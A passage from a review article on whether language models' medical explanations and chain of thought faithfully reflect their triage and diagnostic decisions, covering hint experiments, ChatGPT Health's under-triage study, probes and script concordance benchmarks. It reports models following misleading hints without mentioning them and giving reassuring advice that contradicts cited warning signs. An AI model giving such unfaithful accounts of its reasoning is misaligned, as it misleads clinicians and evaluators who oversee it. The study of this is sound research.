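The last two columns come from a subset of 1,153 questions and include responses that resisted the misleading sentence. The bare assertion was more effective and less often mentioned. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 61% of its responses that did not mention the assertion. The rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the asserted option rose by 71 points when the assertion came from an authority, by 53 when it had no particular source, and by only 4 when it came from the patient.

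The two open models left the misleading sentence out of their full chain of thought in only 2% to 19% of cases. So a short explanation that omits a hint does not prove that the longer text omitted it too. This distinction may matter little to a clinician, because the final response is often all that the model's provider shows.

Access to the chain of thought also helped a second model detect bad decisions. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether something other than the clinical evidence had influenced an answer. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected answers. It caught 78% of the affected answers when given gpt-oss-120b's full chain of thought and a description of what to look for. It caught at most 32% from a final response. The description drew on the same data as the test, so the 78% may be too high.

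### What physicians and laypeople rated

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' replies to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions. Ratings are out of 5, and a lower harm score is better.

| Model | Physicians: accuracy | Physicians: completeness | Physicians: potential harm | Laypeople: ease of understanding | Laypeople: actionability |
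|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 3.83 | 4.36 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 4.03 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 4.20 | 3.65 |

The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT-5's replies, while laypeople found them the hardest to understand. Laypeople trusted ChatGPT-5 and Claude almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.91, even though the physicians saw a difference in accuracy. Agreement among raters was only moderate in both groups.

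The physicians' ratings in this exercise are useful evidence about plausibility and medical quality. They cannot measure faithfulness, although Afolabi and colleagues describe this part of the exercise as an assessment of it. The physicians rated whether replies were accurate, complete, logical and safe, but they could not see what had produced them. A physician could therefore give full marks to a reply that depended on a hint, if the hint was correct. The prompt had also asked for concise answers without unnecessary detail, so there was often little reasoning to judge.

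### Which results survive

In a deletion test, redundant evidence makes a cue that the model used look unimportant, while random variation in the model's answers makes an unused cue look important. Random variation therefore cannot explain why few cited cues were found to be individually necessary, since it would if anything have made the rates too high. Redundancy could explain it, so the finding does not show that the models ignored those cues.

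| Finding | Could redundant evidence explain it? | Could random variation explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a cited cue seldom changes the answer | Yes | No |
| Wrong answers depend more on cited cues than right ones do | Partly | Yes |
| Text and answer both stay the same after a clinical edit | Yes, and the answer was usually still defensible | No |
| A cue that explanations never cite has a large effect | No | Unlikely with 50 answers per version |
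| Models follow a wrong hint without mentioning it | No | No |

The two findings that withstand both objections show that an explanation can leave out something that changed the answer. The evidence from hints is stronger, because the medical example of an uncited cue comes from a single question. Neither finding shows how often this happens with ordinary patients, whose notes seldom contain a sentence stating the wrong diagnosis. But misleading material does get into records in other ways. Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a diagnostic error that staff copy from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

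### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, make the general case against treating chain of thought as an account of how a model reached its answer. They set four conditions for a faithful account:

- *Causal relevance*: changing a written step should be able to change the conclusion.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion should come from the written reasoning rather than from something else.
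- *Completeness*: the text should include every factor that was critical to the answer.
- *Soundness*: the steps should follow proper standards of reasoning. This condition is less strict, since a model may really have reasoned badly.

Their evidence includes hint experiments and cases in which a model writes down a wrong intermediate result but then uses the right one. Another example comes from Lindsey and colleagues' research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the answer with something like a memorised table. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school.

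Barez and colleagues think that the design of language models makes such mismatches likely. A model runs many calculations in parallel, and several may lead to the same answer, but the text can present only one sequence of steps. They argue that this matters because researchers rely on the text. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 217 made claims that would fail if the chain of thought did not reflect the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

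Their conclusion is milder than their title. They accept that chain of thought can be useful for communicating with people and detecting misbehaviour, but object to treating it as sufficient without further tests. They also accept that a model may need the written steps to answer hard problems. The text would then be part of the computation, which seriously limits what tests on easy exam questions can show.

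Zaman and Srivastava (2025) offer the best reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that hint experiments treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process has to leave things out. An explanation that never mentions the hint may still contain the reasoning through which the hint changed the answer.

They test this by separating two routes. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

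- direct effect = p(hint, original text) − p(no hint, original text)
- indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted text) − p(no hint, original text)

The "hinted text" is the chain of thought that the model wrote when the hint was present, and the "original text" is the one it wrote without the hint. Suppose a professor's hint favours home care for a patient who needs an ambulance. With the original text and no hint, the model gives home care a probability of 0.10. Adding only the hint raises this to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Using the hinted text without the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In this example, the hint affects the answer mostly through the text, even if the word "professor" never appears in it.

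Zaman and Srivastava found positive indirect effects for all three of their smaller models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on three sets of general-knowledge questions with a professor's hint. Results for other hints and two larger models were more mixed. For Qwen-3-32B, a hint hidden in the question's formatting code had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the model's written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

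Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in medicine. They took 40 chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had adopted a wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each chain off at various points, attached the first part to the unaltered question and let the model finish. When the misleading sentence was an invented clinical claim, the probability of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the text. When it was a bare assertion, this happened about 72% of the way through. They did not compare these chains with unaffected ones, so the later rise may partly reflect when the model normally settles on an answer.

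These results count against the idea that a model's chain of thought never affects its answer. A second argument from Zaman and Srivastava is weaker. They generated many answers to each hinted question and found that the chance of at least one mentioning the hint rose with the number of attempts, to nearly 90% after 16 attempts for one model. They take this to suggest that the shorter accounts were merely incomplete. But this chance cannot fall as attempts are added, and a model that mentioned the hint at random in 10% of its answers would do so at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time. The rise was much smaller for hints hidden in formatting or symbols, which suggests that the type of hint matters. A high chance over 16 attempts is also of little help to a clinician, who normally reads only one answer.

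The reply shows that an omitted hint does not make the rest of the text irrelevant. It does less to show that the text can be trusted. In the home-care example, the clinician would read a medical argument for keeping the patient at home. That argument did influence the answer, but the model would not have produced it without the professor's hint, which is what the clinician most needs to know.

Barez and colleagues consider the objection that people rationalise too, so the standard for models may be unfairly high. They answer that critical fields have other evidence, such as official documents, for checking what people say, whereas researchers often accept a model's text without checking it. The comparison with doctors supports asking models for less than a complete explanation. The Plymouth GPs could not list the weights behind their prescribing, and nobody would expect a model to describe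 every calculation. An evaluator can instead decide in advance which influences would be unacceptable, such as a stated answer, the patient's sex where it has no medical bearing, or arrival by ambulance, and test whether each one changes the model's answer and whether the explanation reports it.

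## When triage explanations and triage decisions come apart

In the hint experiments, models left something that had changed their answers out of their explanations. Models can also make the opposite mistake, citing the right evidence but making a decision that does not follow from it. This can be dangerous in triage, because the patient may act on the decision, and someone who checks only the explanation will find little wrong.

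### ChatGPT Health and the asthma case

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot that lets users connect their medical records. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its advice in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* that February. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the team wrote 60 vignettes across 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each. The team tested every vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, for a total of 960 responses.

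The scale had four levels: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 52% of responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly. But according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, it told patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to seek evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also advised 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as book an appointment.

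epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that playing down the symptoms shifted recommendations towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. For example, if 5% of recommendations would have been less urgent anyway, that odds ratio would raise the share to 38%. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

In Ramaswamy's main example, ChatGPT Health's explanation for a patient with asthma included early warning signs of respiratory failure, but its advice was to wait rather than seek emergency treatment. According to Mount Sinai, the explanations often included dangerous findings while the advice was still reassuring.

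A rationale-agreement score could easily miss the problem. Suppose a physician's reference rationale lists three reasons for concern: worsening breathlessness, little relief from the inhaler, and early signs of respiratory failure. An explanation that mentions all three has a reasoning recall of 3/3, whether it ends with "go to the emergency department now" or "see a doctor within 48 hours". If the reference includes the recommendation as a fourth item, recall for the explanation with the wrong advice falls only to 3/4, which is higher than any model's average in Wu and colleagues' tests on case reports. To catch the mistake, an evaluator has to score the advice separately or check whether it follows from the reasons.

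*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports such mismatches in cancer care. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning text mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate because it committed more readily to some action, often the wrong one, so a low rate is not necessarily a good sign.

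### How much the answer format matters

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions.

The prompt did resemble an exam. It required the model to answer with one of four letters and a confidence score, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such rules affect the results.

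They first traced the 52% to four of the 60 vignettes, the only ones for which the emergency department was the sole acceptable answer. Two described asthma and two described ketoacidosis. One vignette for each condition included measurements and the other gave only symptoms. Each vignette had 16 versions, which gave 64 responses, and 33 of these were not urgent enough. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, so the failure rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. The 52% does not include the strokes or allergic reactions.

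The correct triage level for the asthma patient is also debatable. The patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who audited Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. Even so, ChatGPT Health's explanation does not fit its advice. If the patient had early signs of respiratory failure, waiting a day or two is hard to defend, and if not, the explanation overstated the danger.

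The required answer format can change a model's triage advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models their own asthma case, with the same clinical content each time, and asked them to answer with either a letter or free text, 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs with letters and in all 25 with free text. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

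However, free text did not help when they ran six models on the original 60 vignettes, each in its original wording and in a version rewritten to sound like a patient.

| Wording | Required answer | Acceptable answers, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
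| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks because the scoring left out conditions in the advice. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the free-text answers typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. Two language-model judges had to assign each answer to one of the four levels while ignoring any conditions attached to the main recommendation, and they often put this advice at 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text answer they scored as under-triage was at that level. About 60% of all free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. A model's explanation can therefore appear to conflict with its decision when a judge ignores the conditions in that decision.

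Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their replication does not rule out under-triage by that model. They also used one version of each vignette instead of 16. On those versions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, so their 16.7% should be compared with 25%. In an earlier draft, they blamed the format rather than the models' capability. They have since narrowed that claim, because each format produces new answers and their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

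A real conversation isn't necessarily safer than an exam prompt either. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study, in which models gave accurate triage advice on their own but did much worse when real people supplied the information. Some users left out details or misunderstood the first reply.

OpenAI has changed the product since the test. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. In July, OpenAI opened the health features to users across the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to TechTarget's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Health to all adult U.S. users*, free users get GPT-5.5 Instant, paying users can choose the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and ChatGPT can now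 use connected health information in any conversation if the user allows it. The 52% therefore applies to an early version. Repeating the 960 prompts would show whether the newer models' advice on asthma matches their explanations.

### Looking for urgency inside the model

A model might give the wrong advice because its internal activations did not encode the danger, or because that information had too little influence on the answer. Two studies tried to distinguish these possibilities with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations. Both report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen urgent case higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

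In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) probed three open models on the same 60 vignettes. The AUC for emergencies was between 0.95 and 1.00 while the models processed the case, but just before they produced a letter, it was 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B.

The AUC fell about as far when the models were about to write free text, so the drop alone cannot explain why the two formats gave different results. Qwen3-8B still chose an acceptable letter for 75% of the vignettes, so information about urgency must have reached its answer in some form that the probe missed.

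Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a heart emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B's free-text answers caught 45% of the hazards, while a probe of its internal state detected them with an AUC of 0.98. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour, but an AUC and a detection rate are not on the same scale.

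The probe may also have had an easier task than it seems. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only which texts physicians wrote would have an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues tried to correct the model's answers by pushing its internal state towards the pattern typical of the hazards it had caught. The strongest push corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. So the model probably did encode more about danger than its answers showed, but how much more is uncertain.

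### Triage as a conversation unfolds

A vignette presents all the findings at once, but a triage nurse has to collect them by talking to the patient. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models make better decisions as a conversation goes on. They used 425 conversations generated by language models from emergency department records and 50 written by two experienced clinicians. Six models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level after the first four turns, which cover the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns.

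The researchers scored the levels with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors much more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of patients whose correct level is i and whose assigned level is j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the same assigned levels were shuffled randomly among patients. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing it with level 2. The numerator is the average squared error, and the denominator is the average expected by chance.

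Suppose there are five patients, whose correct levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Assigned levels | Average squared error | Expected by chance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.94 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Giving everyone level 3 is never wrong by more than two levels, but it scores 0 because it does not distinguish between patients. The second row is closer to what Srirag and colleagues observed, since the models mostly assigned levels 2 and 3.

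The next table shows QWK for complete written records and for the simulated conversations. The last column covers a sample of 50 simulated cases in which the models could choose when to commit to a triage level.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Model chooses when to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.280 |
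| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.295 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.195 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.016 |

Three clinicians judged the same 50 cases and scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. They usually waited longer than the models before deciding. Waiting would probably not have helped the models much, because they were not clearly more accurate when given the whole conversation than when given only the first four turns.

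Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. When they deleted the first four turns, QWK at the first checkpoint fell by between 0.03 and 0.21, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. But by the end of the conversation, the drop from deleting the opening was at most 0.09, and for three of the six models it was not clearly different from zero. This may be because the models could often work out the chief complaint from the later turns. The evidence that the models gained little from later findings is therefore stronger than the evidence that the opening fixed their decisions.

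The later turns contained useful evidence, and the models could find it. Srirag and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list the warning signs that came after the opening. In the simulated conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 signs for a level 1 patient and 1.8 for a level 5 patient. In the clinician-written conversations, they agreed on 5.0 and 0.8. Yet all six models tended to rate level 1 patients as less urgent than they were. The lists came from a separate prompt, so they show what the models could extract from the text, but not what they would have cited to explain a triage decision.

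For the four open models, the researchers also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct level. Average surprisal rose in all four during the simulated conversations, although it should fall if a model uses new evidence well. For Qwen-3.5-27B it rose from 2.51 to 3.71, which corresponds to p falling from about 8% to 2%. Its QWK fell much less sharply, so the model may mainly have become more confident in wrong levels it already favoured.

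The comparison with clinicians has several limits. It used only simulated conversations, and the models did better on those written by clinicians, with final scores of 0.48 to 0.63. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, although they did not see the correct levels or the models' answers. One had worked in emergency departments for two years, another for one year and the third for three months. Near-perfect agreement from such a group is surprising, because Srirag and colleagues cite studies in which American triage nurses made errors often enough to be worth measuring. The simulated patients may have been easier for clinicians to classify than real ones.

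Srirag and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning in the main runs. When they turned it on in a separate test, the final scores of all six models fell on the simulated conversations. On the clinician-written conversations, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score after four turns from 0.52 to 0.69 but lowered its final score from 0.48 to 0.41.

### Mentioning a finding and giving it weight

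A model gives weight to a finding if changing that finding changes its decision. Mentioning the finding in an explanation doesn't show that it had weight. Nearly all the Plymouth GPs mentioned family history, but it had little effect on their prescribing. Similarly, a model can mention early respiratory failure when explaining an asthma triage decision, even if that finding had little effect on the decision.

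Suppose two models generate the same explanation for the asthma patient, citing the warning signs of respiratory failure. Model A recommends going to the emergency department, and model B recommends seeing a doctor within 48 hours. The table shows the probability that each model gives to "emergency". The remaining probability goes to "within 48 hours".

| Text given to the model | Model A | Model B |
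|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Warning signs alone | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Note without the warning signs | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two models have the same rationale agreement because their explanations are identical. Their sufficiency scores are also close, at 0.99 for model A and 0.98 for model B. Model B scores well because the warning signs influence it so little that it still answers "within 48 hours" when given only those signs. Both common explanation measures therefore give a high score to a model that cites signs of respiratory failure but advises waiting.

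Comprehensiveness does separate the models. Deleting the warning signs lowers model A's confidence in its answer by 0.75 but raises model B's confidence in "within 48 hours" from 0.80 to 0.90, so DeYoung and colleagues' formula gives model B a score of −0.10. The negative score shows that the cited findings counted against the decision. Carton and colleagues' bounded version changes this score to 0, which is also what redundant evidence would score.

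Sufficiency can detect a different kind of failure. Suppose model B gave "emergency" a probability of 0.70 when shown only the warning signs. Its confidence in "within 48 hours" would then fall from 0.80 to 0.30, and sufficiency would be only 0.50. Something else in the note, perhaps a friend's remark that the attack was nothing serious, must have outweighed the warning signs.

| Measure | Detects whether a finding is mentioned | Detects how much weight it has |
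|---|---|---|
| Rationale agreement | Yes | No |
| Judge who compares the explanation with the decision | Yes | Only if the two visibly conflict |
| Sufficiency | No | Only if other text outweighs the cited findings |
| Comprehensiveness | No | Yes, unless redundant evidence hides the effect |
| Cue weights from varied vignettes | No | Yes, if the cues vary independently |
| Counterfactual simulation | No | Indirectly, if the explanation leads to wrong predictions about new cases |

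An evaluator who has measured a cue's weight accurately still needs a standard for judging whether that weight is right. For example, the warning signs move model B by 10 percentage points, but calling that too little requires a standard. Clinicians' own weights can be wrong, as Yang and Thompson found, so a better standard for a triage model is how often patients with these signs deteriorate within 48 hours. That rate still does not settle how many unnecessary emergency visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed case of respiratory failure.

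## Testing how beliefs change as findings arrive

Evaluators can also ask how much each new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis, without using explanations. Medical educators have tested trainees this way since about 2000 with the *script concordance test*. A "script" is a clinician's stored knowledge of an illness, linking it to its usual features and treatments. The examinee reads a short case, considers one possible diagnosis and learns one new finding, then rates how the finding changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

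### Scoring an answer against a panel

*Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) gives the example of a 45-year-old man who has had chest pain and breathlessness for five hours. The hypothesis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The new finding is that his right leg is swollen and has dilated veins. This suggests a clot in the leg, part of which could have travelled to the lungs. The examinee has to decide how strongly the finding supports the hypothesis.

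The answer key comes from a panel of experienced clinicians, who each take the test alone:

credit = panel members who chose that answer / panel members who chose the most common answer

Suppose that seven of ten panel members choose +2, two choose +1 and one chooses 0.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

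The test score is the average credit, written as a percentage. If other doctors chose answers in the same proportions as the panel, their average on this question would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 0.14, or 77%. A score well below 100% can therefore match an experienced doctor's.

Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend panels of 10 to 20 people. They want some disagreement because questions that moderately divide the panel are better at separating experienced examinees from beginners, though very wide disagreement mostly adds noise.

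Scores tend to rise with experience. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), students averaged 51.6%, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2% and specialists 76.7%. The gap was much smaller in *Construct validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2019), where students averaged 64.9% and experienced GPs 70.4%.

### How language models score

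McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, assembled 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). The later version published in *NEJM AI* covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

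Models built for step-by-step reasoning chose −2 and +2 too often. Many models also reacted to findings that should not have changed their answers. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding, and that models treated it as significant about 90% of the time, while clinicians ignored it. However, if the panels' answers determined which findings counted as irrelevant, the clinicians succeeded partly by definition.

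The scoring method makes these results harder to interpret. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) calculated what an examinee who answered 0 to every question would score on three real tests.

| Test | Always 0 | Random answers | Students | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2% | 35.8% | 51.6% | 71.2% |
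| Neurology | 53.2% | 35.9% | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| General surgery | 51.7% | 42.6% | – | 68.1% |

Someone who answered 0 to every question on the radiation oncology test, without reading any of them, would score slightly higher than the average student. Gemini's 52.1% is also about what this strategy scored, although McCoy and colleagues used a different set of questions. Their results would be easier to judge alongside the score from always answering 0 on their 750 questions.

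Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage found in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* that examinees could also raise their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. They concluded that test makers should not use this kind of panel scoring. A model that favours the ends of the scale will lose credit even if it always gets the direction right.

The meaning of the scale also varies. In Wan and colleagues' version, +2 means "much more likely", but in the example that Lubarsky and colleagues give, it means "certain or almost certain". A finding that raises the chance of an embolism from 5% to 30% makes it much more likely, but far from certain. Some of the models' apparent overconfidence could therefore come from how they read the scale. Scoring only the direction of each answer would help to check this. Misreading the scale would not explain the models'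 reactions to irrelevant findings, because the right answer for those is 0 however the test words the other points.

Lubarsky and colleagues suggest including fewer questions whose most common panel answer is 0. That would make the "always 0" strategy less effective, but it would also remove questions that test whether an examinee can ignore an irrelevant finding.

### Several diagnoses and a series of findings

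*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to emergency medicine. The 2026 version has 194 cases based on real patients' notes, each with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives a new finding paired with one of the diagnoses. It scores the finding's effect from −2 to +2, writes a one-sentence rationale and reranks all the diagnoses. Physicians also wrote a rationale for each of the 787 pairs.

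The main score is a weighted kappa, like the one Srirag and colleagues used for triage levels, but with linear weights:

wᵢⱼ = |i − j| / 4

Here i is the physicians' score and j is the model's. When the physicians' score is +2, a model score of −2 counts four times as much as a model score of +1.

Suppose the physicians score four findings +2, +1, −1 and −2, and the model scores them +2, +2, −1 and −1. Two of the model's scores match the physicians' and two are off by one point, so the average weight is 0.125. Shuffling the model's scores would give an average of 0.4375, so κ is 1 − 0.125/0.4375, or 0.71.

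The table shows the agreement between each model's updates and the physicians', with and without the physician's rationale for that step. It also shows how often the model's final diagnosis was correct when it received the findings one by one or all together.

| Model | κ, model alone | κ, with physician's rationale | Correct diagnosis, step by step | Correct diagnosis, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
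| o4-mini | 0.691 | 0.809 | 65.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.795 | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.796 | 70.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.672 | 0.795 | 62.4% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.657 | 0.762 | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.756 | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.538 | 0.719 | 49.5% | 53.1% |

Extended reasoning did not help. GPT-5.2 Thinking's updates were no better than GPT-5.2's, and Claude 4.5 Thinking ranked the diagnoses less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

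Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models may be weak at updating their beliefs rather than lacking medical knowledge, because the physicians' rationales improved every model's score without adding new facts about the patient. But some of these rationales come close to giving the answer. In one, the statement that a fast pulse is nonspecific and can also reflect fever or dehydration points to a score near 0. In another, the phrase "the least likely diagnosis" gives pulmonary embolism's place in the ranking. Hase and colleagues found the same problem, called label leakage, in written explanations.

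In the last two columns, seven of the eight models did worse when they received all the findings together. This also fits poorly with the idea that updating is the main problem, because models should then do better when they get everything at once. The prompts may explain some of this, since the prompt with all the findings asked for a diagnosis with no explanation.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes build up. Between the first and third findings, the share of cases in which the model's top diagnosis was correct fell for all eight models. It fell from 68.0% to 54.4% for Phi-4, but by less than a percentage point for o4-mini. Each prompt includes the model's previous ranking, so an early error can affect later answers. Fournier and colleagues advise against linking questions in this way, because an examinee can then be penalised several times for one mistake. Mehandru and colleagues linked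 them deliberately, because doctors in an emergency department also build on their earlier judgements.

### When two physicians disagree

Two emergency physicians scored every ER-Reason item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

If the benchmark had treated the first physician's answers as correct, the second physician would have scored 52.6%. A model with the same score would seem to fail nearly half the test, although it would agree with the first physician as often as a qualified colleague did. Any benchmark that relies on one expert needs a second expert's score for comparison.

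A model can also beat the second expert without having better judgement. Suppose physicians in general split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, like the panel in the embolism example. The chance that two of them agree is the sum of the squared shares:

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%

If 70% of physicians give the most common answer, a model that always gives that answer will agree with a randomly chosen physician 70% of the time. The chance that two randomly chosen physicians agree is the sum of the squares of each answer's share, which can never be larger than the largest share. The model will therefore agree with physicians at least as often as they agree with each other. A model that exceeds the agreement rate between physicians may only be good at predicting what most physicians would answer.

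The models' kappas cannot be compared with the 52.6%, because kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. In the worked example, κ was 0.71 although only half of the answers matched exactly. Mehandru and colleagues want models to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other. For the physicians, however, they report exact agreement and a rank correlation, not a weighted kappa, so it is unclear whether o4-mini's 0.691 falls short. The final rankings allow a better comparison. The two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.766, while the models' rankings correlated with the physicians' consensus at 0.44 to 0.63.

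ER-Reason has a third physician settle disagreements, which produces a single answer key but hides how divided physicians are. A traditional script concordance test gives partial credit for minority answers. With only two initial opinions, ER-Reason cannot show whether half of all physicians would give the rejected answer or almost no others would.

The problem is probably worse for written rationales, because clinicians can choose which findings to mention as well as how to interpret them. MedCaseReasoning takes each reference rationale from a single case report, with no second account for comparison. Benchmark developers could ask another clinician to write a rationale for each case and score it the same way as the model's.

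### Whether a model's reasons match its updates

Mehandru and colleagues also report a coherence rate, which is how often a diagnosis that a model scored above or below 0 moved in the same direction in the model's own ranking. The rate ranged from 87.4% for Claude 4.5 Thinking to 100% for GPT-5.2.

This analysis compares only the score and the ranking, which the model produces in the same response, so it does not test the written rationales. Suppose a model writes that a fast pulse is nonspecific, scores it +2 for pulmonary embolism and moves embolism up the list. Its answer counts as coherent even though the rationale supports a score near 0. The models wrote a rationale for every update, but Mehandru and colleagues do not report a score for these rationales. A researcher could show each rationale to a judge without the model's score, ask which score it supports, and compare the two. A match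 would show that the rationale and the update were consistent, but not that the rationale had produced the update.

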